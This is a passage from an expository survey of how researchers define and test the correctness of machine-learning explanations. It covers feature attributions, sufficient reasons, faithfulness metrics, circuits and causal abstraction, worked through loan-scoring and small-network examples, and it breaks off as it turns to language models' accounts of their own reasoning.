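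Nearly all existing methods belong to the last family, which gives the weakest guarantee. In one of Amgoud and Cooper's examples, a model recommends the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. If the friend liked skiing instead, it would recommend the mountains. But on a mild day it recommends the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing, so "likes skiing" explains the freezing-day recommendation without ruling out the cinema in general.

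The axioms do not determine which explanation a method in this family should give. Most existing methods pick the changed input closest to the original, and the axioms allow any measure of distance. In the loan example, correcting any pair of features other than history and utilisation together leads to approval, which leaves five pairs. A measure that counts changed features ranks all five equally, while one that reflects how hard each correction is would rank some above others.

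### Are axioms more than sanity checks?

Haufe and colleagues accept that axioms such as sensitivity are "meaningful sanity checks" but object that they do not define a correct or useful explanation. Their suppressor example supports this, because the SHAP attribution that gives the suppressor all the credit satisfies all four axioms. Satisfying the axioms therefore does not rule out what Haufe and colleagues consider a serious error.

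The objection is stronger for some axioms than for others. An attribution that violates the null-player axiom credits a feature the formula ignores, so it misdescribes the formula. Efficiency and symmetry, however, are conventions for dividing a joint effect. For the term 4·H·U in the loan formula, giving H and U 2 points each is no more accurate than giving one 4 and the other 0. The uniqueness proof shows that only one attribution method satisfies all the axioms, not that its result matches something in the model.

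Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive and propose starting with very simple models, which output 1 inside a box-shaped region of inputs and 0 everywhere else. They add up the attributions for these models to explain more complex ones. But someone still has to choose the attributions for the simple models, and different choices reproduce different existing methods.

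The best defence of axioms is that they make such choices visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that explicit axioms turn a dispute no experiment can settle into a modelling decision, and recommends that researchers report the assumptions behind every attribution. A lender could state that it compares refused applicants with an approved applicant who has a long history and low utilisation, explains the score in log-odds, and divides joint effects equally. An auditor using the same rules would have to get (2, 2, 3, 2.5), so the rules are exact enough to serve as a criterion.

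This helps only if the people who rely on the explanation are told the rules. A notice that lists "delinquency" and "inquiries" doesn't show which reference applicant was used. A lender that wanted to avoid drawing attention to how it treats short credit histories could choose a reference applicant who also has a short history. Credit history would then get an attribution of 0, and the explanation would still satisfy every axiom.

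## Can correctness mean that a stated reason holds for every relevant input?

Some researchers treat an explanation as a general claim about the model instead of scoring it. The claim is false if even one input contradicts it. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) introduces this idea with a story about two friends, Bessie and Clive, who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank turns Clive down and says its AI did so because he is aged 30–45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. Bessie is baffled, because the bank approved her loan and gave her the same reasons.

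The story is fictional, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that earlier experiments found similar conflicts up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. Such a conflict can also occur in our loan example. One applicant has a short history and high utilisation but no other adverse features. This applicant scores 4, so the lender approves the loan. The one-at-a-time attribution is (4, 4, 0, 0) for this applicant and (4, 4, 3, 2.5) for the refused applicant. If the lender reported the two features with the largest attributions, it would name history and utilisation to both applicants.

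### Sufficient reasons and minimal flips

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. If v is the applicant's file and f is the model's decision, a set of features R is sufficient when

for every file x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in R, then f(x) = f(v)

The whole file always satisfies this condition, so the definition also requires R to be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it would break the condition. Researchers call such a set an abductive explanation.

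We assume that each feature in the loan example is either adverse or at its reference value. An adverse feature never lowers the score, so the hardest test of a reason is to set all the other features to their reference values. As we have seen, the delinquency and the inquiries together pass this test, but the history and the utilisation together do not. Adding either the delinquency (a score of 7) or the inquiries (6.5) to the history and the utilisation makes them sufficient. No single feature is sufficient, and there are no other minimal sufficient sets, so the refusal has three sufficient reasons: {D, Q}, {H, U, D} and {H, U, Q}.

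A minimal flip, or contrastive explanation, is a smallest set of features whose values could be changed to get a different decision while the rest of the file stays the same. In the loan example, every pair of features is a minimal flip except the pair of history and utilisation, which leaves five.

| Minimal flip | Score afterwards | Shared with {D, Q} | Shared with {H, U, D} | Shared with {H, U, Q} |
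|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and Q | 4 | D, Q | D | Q |
| H and D | 2.5 | D | H, D | H |
| H and Q | 3 | Q | H | H, Q |
| U and D | 2.5 | D | U, D | U |
| U and Q | 3 | Q | U | U, Q |

Every flip shares at least one feature with every reason. If a flip shared no feature with some reason, someone could make the change while leaving that sufficient reason intact, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same. The minimal flips are exactly the smallest sets of features that overlap with every reason. The same holds with flips and reasons swapped, so a complete list of either is enough to work out the other.

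Under this definition, the lender's notice citing "delinquency and inquiries" gives a sufficient reason for the refusal, and the one citing "history and utilisation" does not. Anyone who accepts the cut-off and the possible values of each feature must agree. The first notice also did better on the sufficiency metric, but that metric tests only one input. The two tests agree here only because the reference values are the worst case for any reason. If some adverse feature could lower the score, a reason could pass the metric but not hold for other applicants.

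### How solvers find a reason

A person can check all 16 possible files when there are four yes-or-no features, but 40 features allow about a trillion. Researchers therefore use a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values satisfies a set of logical constraints. They first translate the model into constraints. For a decision tree, they write each path from the root to a leaf as an implication, which states that if a file meets the conditions on the path, it gets the value at the leaf.

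To find one reason, the procedure starts with the whole file and tries to drop each feature in turn. The solver searches for a file that has the remaining values but gets a different decision. If no such file exists, the feature is unnecessary and the procedure drops it permanently. Otherwise, it keeps the feature.

Suppose we try to drop the features in the order H, U, D, Q. We can drop the history, because the other three features guarantee a refusal, and then the utilisation, because the delinquency and the inquiries are sufficient. We can't drop either of those, so the result is {D, Q}. If we try the delinquency first, we can drop it, but then we need the other three, so the result is {H, U, Q}. Both results are correct, but the order of the features determines which one the applicant receives. The number of searches grows only linearly with the number of features, but each search can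 be very slow.

The time needed to find such a reason depends on the kind of model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list several kinds for which it grows moderately with the size of the model, including decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and models in which raising a feature's value can only push the decision one way. Finding reasons is hard in theory for random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, but solvers can explain large ones in practice. For random forests, solvers were faster than Anchors, a popular method that looks for similar rules but doesn't guarantee that they always hold.

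For neural networks, however, Marques-Silva (2026) writes in *Trustable Explainable AI* that the first experiments on computing these reasons date from 2019 and that there has been no observable improvement since. For now, these reasons can't be computed for large language models. Researchers have instead weakened the claim. Some require a reason to hold only for inputs within a certain distance of the original, which makes the problem closely related to testing whether small changes to an input can change a network's prediction. Others require it to hold only for a recorded sample of inputs, which needs no access to the model's internals. Both kinds of reason are easier to compute, but someone has to choose the distance or the sample, and a reason that holds within it may fail outside it.

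### The dispute over Shapley values

In this field, a feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to check by hand.

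| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so x₁ = 1 is the only sufficient reason and x₂ is irrelevant. But the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Learning first that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output to 1, an increase of 0.25. If we already know that x₂ is 1, the expected output is 1.25, and learning x₁ lowers it to 1, a decrease of 0.25, so the average change for x₁ is zero. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so the average change for x₂ is 0.25.

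Using a single reference input, as in the loan example, doesn't solve the problem. If the reference sets both features to 0, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1. Létoffé and colleagues also construct examples with continuous outputs, to address the objection that a four-row table is unlike a real model.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP from researchers who use it. These researchers acknowledge that some studies have found limitations, but say that SHAP is widely used because of its "demonstrated effectiveness" and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. The original SHAP paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues answer that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP.

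Successful discoveries are some evidence that SHAP helps people find promising hypotheses, but weak evidence that SHAP values describe a model correctly, because a later experiment can confirm a hypothesis even if the SHAP value that led to it was wrong.

A better defence is that the scores correctly measure something other than relevance. The Shapley value of 0 is the right average of the two changes in expected output, and nobody who reads it that way is misled. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or non-zero for an irrelevant one, so a method that measures something else will sometimes fail their test. Still, most people who see a 0 beside x₁ will conclude that x₁ doesn't matter, when here changing x₁ is the only way to change the output.

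Marques-Silva says that the flaw is with the game from which SHAP calculates the values, "and not with Shapley values themselves". The proposed replacement is a game in which a set of features earns 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. In the four-row example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the loan example, H and U each get 1/6, and D and Q each get 1/3, the same as when we explained the lender's decision instead of the score.

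Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a program based on the new game. Their similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average similarity was 0.84 for decision trees that classified irises, but 0 for a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. These figures show how often the choice of game matters, but not which ranking is better. nuSHAP checked sufficiency only on the inputs that SHAP had sampled, so its rankings lacked the guarantee over all inputs that motivated the new game.

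### Measuring how often a reason holds

A reason that holds for 999 applicants out of 1,000 fails the strict definition just as one that holds for half of them does. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with two probabilities:

consistency = the chance that another input given the same explanation has the same prediction

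sufficiency = the chance that another input to which the explanation applies has the same prediction

Suppose a model classifies the landscape in a photograph as "savannah", and the explanation given is that the picture contains a zebra. Consistency concerns only the other pictures that got the zebra explanation, while sufficiency concerns every picture with a zebra, including those explained by something else, such as a baobab tree. Bessie and Clive's bank fails on consistency because it gave the same explanation for two different decisions.

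Both probabilities depend on which inputs occur in practice. If all 16 files in the loan example are equally common, "history and utilisation" has a sufficiency of 0.75, because three of the four files with both features lead to refusal. The exception is the file with no delinquency and no inquiries. Sufficiency falls to 0.1 if 90% of the applicants with a short history and high utilisation have that file, and rises to 0.99 if only 1% do. The sufficiency of "delinquency and inquiries" is 1 however common each file is.

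Consistency alone is easy to satisfy. A lender could tell every refused applicant "delinquency" and every approved applicant "no delinquency", whatever was in their files, and consistency would be perfect. Sufficiency would not be, because only five of the eight possible files with a delinquency lead to refusal. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. This follows from the efficiency axiom, because two inputs with the same numbers and the same baseline must have the same output. It doesn't show that SHAP gives each feature the right number.

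To estimate consistency, a tester takes a sample of inputs and finds, for each one, the share of the other inputs with the same explanation that also have the same prediction. The estimate is the average of these shares. An input whose explanation occurs only once counts as 0, because there is nothing to compare it with. The method for sufficiency is the same, except that the comparison is with every sampled input to which the explanation applies. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most ε if the sample size is at least

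n = (number of possible explanations) × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

For an ε of 0.1, this is about 400 inputs for each possible explanation, and an average squared error of 0.1 still allows the estimate to be off by about 0.3. In practice, small sets of possible explanations needed far fewer inputs. The team used each decision tree as its own explanation, so the true value was 1. An accurate estimate took very few inputs for a tree with 64 leaves, but for a tree with 2,048 leaves, it took 4,300 inputs to reach an estimate of even 0.9.

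If every input has its own explanation, no sample is large enough to measure consistency or sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explanation methods can then agree on every sample anyone could draw, even though one scores perfectly on both measures and the other scores 0.5. In a test on film reviews, highlighting every word had an estimated score of 0 on both, though its true score was 1. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, while always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. On census data, SHAP's estimated consistency rose from 0.02 with exact values to 0.95 after coarse rounding. A low estimate may therefore mean that an explanation is bad or only that it is too specific to check.

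The best method can also change with the population. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners. Of the four methods, Anchors was the most consistent in one group and SHAP was the most consistent in the other. A lender that measured the consistency of its explanations on last year's applicants would have to measure it again if the mix of applicants changed.

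*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to three forms of explanation: feature importance, counterfactuals and rules. For each form, it defines soundness and completeness, with at least one metric for each. A way of explaining a model is "sound" if the model behaves as the explanations describe. It is "complete", in yet another sense of the word, if explanations can be given for the model's outputs on any input.

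Soundness is clearest for rules and counterfactuals, which are already claims about what the model will do. A feature importance score is not such a claim, so judging whether it is correct again runs into the disagreements between faithfulness metrics. Singh and colleagues treat an explanation as correct to the extent that it scores well on the various metrics. A lender that needs a yes-or-no answer would still have to choose a passing score.

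### Many reasons and long reasons

The strict definition sets a clear test, but many explanations can pass it. The refused applicant has three sufficient reasons, and each of the four features appears in two of them. A lender that preferred not to discuss short credit histories could send {D, Q} every time without saying anything false. The applicant would learn what guaranteed the refusal, but not that correcting the utilisation and the delinquency would lead to approval.

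The number of reasons can also become unmanageable. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least 10 adverse features out of 20. For an applicant with all 20, any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. No one could read them all, but a solver can sometimes answer a narrower question about the whole list. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev suggest asking whether gender appears in any reason for a refusal. This is feasible for decision trees, but for some other kinds of model it is harder than finding a single reason.

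Explanations can be needlessly long even when they come from models that people consider readable, such as decision trees. The path to a decision may include conditions that make no difference to it. In experiments with modern tree-learning programs, such conditions often appeared in more than 80% of the paths. A solver can remove them, but the minimal reason that remains may still be too long for a person to use.

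One remedy is a probabilistic reason, which guarantees the decision only with a chosen probability. If all 16 loan files were equally common, a lender that accepted a probability of 75% could give "history and utilisation" as a reason. However, adding a feature to a probabilistic reason can make it less reliable, so dropping features one by one may stop too early, at a set where no single feature can be removed but two could be removed together. Exact computation is usually unrealistic, and Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) propose faster algorithms that ensure only that no single feature can be removed.

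A sufficient reason also guarantees only the predicted class, not the model's confidence, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out. An applicant with a delinquency and inquiries could score 5.5 and narrowly miss approval, or score 9.5, where the odds of default are about 55 times higher. Both refusals have the same reason, {D, Q}. One could instead require the score to stay within a certain distance of the original. If that distance is 3 points, {H, U, D} and {H, U, Q} are still sufficient for the refused applicant, but {D, Q} is not. At 4 points, {D, Q} is sufficient again.

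### Which files count as possible

The standard definition assumes that every combination of feature values can occur. Suppose that everyone with a short history and high utilisation also has recent inquiries, because they keep looking for more credit. The file that showed "history and utilisation" to be insufficient had no inquiries, so it could never exist. Among the files that can exist, the lowest score with a short history and high utilisation is 6.5, so {H, U} becomes a sufficient reason and the notice that failed the test above would pass.

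As with the artificial inputs in faithfulness tests, whether the impossible file should count depends on whether the reason is about the lender's formula or about real applicants. But here, people who disagree could each specify which files they consider possible and use a solver to check the claim against those files.

This is difficult in practice because nobody has a complete list of the rules that real credit files follow. Cooper and Amgoud also show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) that such rules make finding a reason much harder. They propose searching only a sample of the possible inputs, which greatly reduces the worst-case difficulty, but a sample can miss an applicant for whom the reason fails.

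### Errors in software that gives guarantees

A mathematical guarantee is useful only if the software computes what the definition requires. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported many incorrect results from PyXAI, a program that computes formal explanations for models built from decision trees. The program's developers responded in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*.

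They accepted that one fault was real. In a random forest, each tree votes for a decision, and the program mishandled ties. Some of its explanations were therefore wrong, though apparently not often, and PyXAI's *Release Notes* list a version that fixes the problem. These errors could occur even if the solver worked perfectly, because its constraints described a slightly different model from the one making the decisions.

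The developers said most of the other discrepancies arose because the critics define an explanation differently. In their example, a model approves a medicine for anyone over 5 who is either no older than 30 or has not had a certain vaccine. The patient is 25 and unvaccinated. The critics' definition uses the patient's exact values, so the only minimal reason is "age is 25". PyXAI uses the conditions inside the model and gives two reasons, "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and not vaccinated". The critics count the second reason as an error because age alone is enough.

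Both definitions are exact, and under each one the answer follows from the model. The developers argue that theirs is more useful, because a doctor who knew that no child should take the medicine would notice the mistake in "over 5" but not in "age is 25". Their definition is also a better guide to what would change the decision. From the critics' version, a reader learns only that a different age could change it, although 26 would not. The program's version shows that the patient would have to be 5 or younger, or over 30 and vaccinated.

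Some of the critics, including Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, have also worked on replacing exact values with more general conditions. So both groups value general reasons, and they agree about what the medicine model does. They still reach opposite verdicts on "over 5 and not vaccinated" because they use different exact definitions of correctness.

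## Does looking inside the model give a stricter criterion?

Faithfulness metrics, Shapley values and sufficient reasons all depend only on the output a model gives for each input, so they cannot distinguish the lender that multiplies from the one that looks up its scores in a table. An account of the steps inside the model could distinguish them. It also seems to leave less room for dispute, because anyone with access to the model can inspect the steps.

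Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal parts to work out which algorithm it runs. They can record every number the network computes and change any of them mid-calculation.

In one sense, researchers already know everything about how a network works, because they have all of its numbers. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) start from this point and ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of those numbers and not a "just-so" story.

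### Swapping a value between two runs

They require the algorithm and the network to respond to changes in the same way. They treat both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that matching changes to the algorithm and the network always produce matching results.

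*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, stores the result at location L1, stores z at L2, and then adds the two. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6). We then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the value at L1 with the one from the (4, 5, 6) run. This swap is called an interchange intervention. In the hypothesised algorithm, it changes the partial sum from 3 to 9 and the output from 6 to 12.

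Suppose two networks always add correctly. Network A stores x + y at L1 and z at L2, while network B stores x at L1 and y + z at L2.

| Run | Algorithm's output | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 6 = 15 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) with L1 from (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Network B fails the test, although its outputs for ordinary inputs are the same as network A's.

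Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, network A scores 100%. Network B matches only when both inputs have the same y, which is one swap in ten, so it scores 10%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a less extreme case, in which the network is right on all four possible inputs. The algorithm has two internal variables, and each allows 16 swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on 6 of the 32 swaps, so it scores 81.25%.

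In the loan example, the hypothesis would be that the model multiplies history by utilisation and then adds the other terms. If so, swapping the reference applicant's product into the refused applicant's run should lower the score from 9.5 to 5.5. This would test whether the model multiplies, but not which of the two attributions is accurate.

Large networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two language models on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, which got 88% of the answers right, partly matched a logical algorithm for the task, while a simpler network, which got 46% right, showed no sign of it. For partial matches, the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues defines a graded version of causal abstraction. Anyone using it has to choose how to compare two results, how often to test each intervention, how to combine the comparisons and what the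 passing score is. Shanklin and colleagues found much the same choices, apart from the passing score, in metrics that use only outputs.

### Removing everything outside a circuit

Another approach starts with the network instead of an algorithm. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to produce some behaviour. Researchers measure its faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

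The best-known circuit is in GPT-2, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Its preference is the gap between its scores for the right name and the wrong one, and the circuit's faithfulness is

100 × (gap with only the circuit active) / (gap in the full model)

The researchers who found the circuit reported 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. Some versions gave more than 100%, meaning the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave less than 0% because the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

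The results vary because disabling a component, like removing an input feature, means choosing a replacement for its value. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over other sentences, or its value from one other sentence. Averaging over sentences of the same form removes information about which names appear but keeps the information that a name should come next. Setting the value to zero removes both. Researchers must also decide whether to disable whole components or single connections, and whether to do so at every word. Miller and colleagues list six such choices and show that seven earlier studies each combined them differently.

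The score even depends on whether we average across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's gaps for two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both pairs average 2.5, so if we average first, the circuit scores 100%, although it reproduces neither sentence's gap. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 50% and 300%, which average 175%. In the GPT-2 experiments, single sentences sometimes scored tens of thousands of per cent.

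Miller and colleagues then used tiny networks built from known programs, so the mechanism was known in advance. One network computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of the same length. Whether this connection counts as part of the circuit depends on what replaces its value. It counts if the replacement is zero, which removes the position, but not if the replacement comes from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuit fully, but all three succeeded once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of replacement as the methods used.

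Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task is undefined until someone specifies the removal method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to define the behaviour with equivalent ones, or paraphrasing the prompts, can also produce a substantially different circuit.

### Many mechanisms for one network

Even if everyone agrees on the test, more than one explanation can pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two internal layers, each with three neurons (units that hold one number each).

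There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that both inputs are not 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The researchers count two explanations of a network as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

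They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way to read its neurons as logical steps that fit the neurons' values. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, and more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly (100% interchange intervention accuracy), and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

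Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, so the totals probably overstate how many meaningfully different explanations there are. But the two algorithms are competing explanations however the circuits are counted, and swapping values could not distinguish between them.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the internal layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but did not remove the problem.

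These networks are far smaller than a language model. The team also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers, so they do not know how many complete circuits it has. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

### When the map does the work

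The addition example assumed that the partial sum was stored in a place of its own. Trained networks usually spread a variable across many neurons, each of which also helps store other things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether the objects match in both pairs. Researchers expected it to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the results. They could not find groups of neurons that carried out these steps, but they found the algorithm after rotating the network's internal values into new coordinates.

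An alignment map is a reversible function that performs such a change of coordinates. Researchers apply it to the internal values from both runs, swap one coordinate, convert back and let the network finish. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, trains the map so that the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. Researchers usually allow only rotations or similar linear maps. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses such a map to study arithmetic in the language model Llama.

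The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some set of values that would produce it. The network also needs enough parts to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

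The proof works because a complicated enough map can identify the input from the internal values, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and set the internal values so that the network gives that output. The algorithm then runs in the map rather than in the network. If the lender with the table stored its scores in a network that met these conditions, the test would find multiplication there too.

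The proof shows only that such a map exists, so the team tested whether training could find one, using maps of increasing complexity. They used a task like the one with John and Mary, and language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The most complex maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models whose parameters were still random. They also did well on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of the largest model's training, although that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

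However, on the task with two pairs of objects, one algorithm stayed near 50% even with a complex map, probably because the map was still not powerful enough. More importantly, a map trained with one set of names had low accuracy when tested with another. A map that had found a real mechanism for tracking names should have worked for new ones. The maps had passed an ordinary test on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on unfamiliar inputs catches some false explanations that ordinary tests miss.

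### Is a linear map a safe restriction?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the definition needs a restriction. They propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some map from "a suitable class". Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem in the philosophy of mind, arguing that under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical object could count as running a given program.

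One reason to think linear maps are suitable is that if a linear map can extract some information, later parts of the network can probably use it easily. Researchers have also used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and the state of a board game. In 2025, the three philosophers knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear map.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who search only with linear maps will mostly find linear variables. It also has a clear exception, since some smaller networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. A rule that allowed only linear maps would reject a correct account of these networks. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that linear maps tracked the language model's real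 ability more closely than complex ones did. This inclined them to trust linear maps, but they admit that they could not justify this formally, and they recommend deciding case by case.

Newer work shows that linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that stores the gender of a sentence's subject but never uses it to choose between "is" and "are". A small numerical example shows how a swap can still make gender appear to control the verb.

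Let g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let the verb be "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. We can change coordinates with the reversible linear map a = g + n and b = g.

| Run | a | b | g = b | n = a − b | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | is |
| The woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | is |
| The man, with a from the woman | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | are |

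Swapping *a* carries the difference in gender into *n* and changes the verb. The reverse swap gives "is". Both results fit the hypothesis that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, but the map created the connection between gender and verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the coordinate a "parasite feature". They prove that a linear map can produce one whenever one direction in the network's internal values separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

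They found this false gender rule in a real language model, though nobody would believe it. They also found a more tempting hypothesis about Llama, which adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy: that it carries a one, as people do on paper. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reliably produce this result, but a slightly more flexible linear map did.

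When the researchers deleted the two dimensions in which the map had located the carry, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other parts of a network sometimes make up for such a loss, so the deletion is not conclusive. But the internal values also formed the same pattern as in the gender case, with one direction separating the sums and a perpendicular one changing the answer. For real agreement between subject and verb, the directions were not perpendicular, and each sentence already lay in the region that gave its own verb. A high score for this explanation was therefore not good evidence that Llama carries a one, though it may still do so.

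An auditor could make the same mistake with a lender's network. If the network stored applicants' sex without using it, a parasite feature could make it look as if changing the sex changed the decision.

### Choosing between explanations that pass

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that defenders of distributed alignment search made this argument when critics described an earlier kind of illusion. The argument works for someone who only wants to control the output, since the swap in Llama changed the answer as intended, but it does not help the auditor, who wants to know what the network does when nobody interferes with it.

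Choosing a single explanation requires further criteria, and simplicity is the obvious candidate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself, so agreement with the network cannot be enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard give another reason to value simplicity. Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, except that it gives 20 for (7, 7, 7). The algorithm "add, but give 20 for three sevens" matches the network better than "add" does. But only "add" lets us describe the 20 as a mistake, and it may better predict the network's output for numbers we have not tried.

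Simplicity is harder to turn into a rule. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by choosing the smallest, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it has one more neuron than an entirely different one. A short algorithm may also need a very complicated map, so the map's complexity should presumably count too. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal values. They proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

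Philosophers of science have also valued unification, or explaining many observations with one account. By this standard, a proposed carrying mechanism would gain support if the same part of the network also handled carrying in longer sums or in subtraction. Méloux and colleagues mention people's preference for unified explanations and recommend testing an explanation in several ways, but they do not give a rule for weighing the results. They also suggest that stricter forms of causal abstraction could help, because these require a reason for leaving out any part of the network.

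There may be no rule that always leaves one explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so they can use whichever is more convenient. Rival explanations of a network, by contrast, agree on the inputs and swaps that researchers have tried but may disagree on others, as the maps that failed on new names show.

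## When does a language model's account of itself count as accurate?

A language model can also describe its own reasoning in words. Suppose one handles the loan application and writes, "The delinquency and the recent inquiries indicate a high risk." Metrics built for feature scores cannot test this sentence as it stands. Infidelity requires a number for each feature, which the sentence lacks. Comprehensiveness requires a set of features to remove, but a text can make claims that no such set expresses, such as that an old delinquency counts for less than a recent one. The sentence can also be read in several ways, as a bare list of features can.

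It also matters whether the model writes the text before or after its answer. An explanation written afterward cannot have influenced the answer. But many models first write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought. A language model produces text piece by piece, using everything written so far as input, so this reasoning becomes part of the input to the answer. The model can still work out the answer directly from the question, without using the reasoning. A chain of thought may therefore be a cause of the answer, a report on how the model reached it, both or neither.

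### Mentioning what changed the answer

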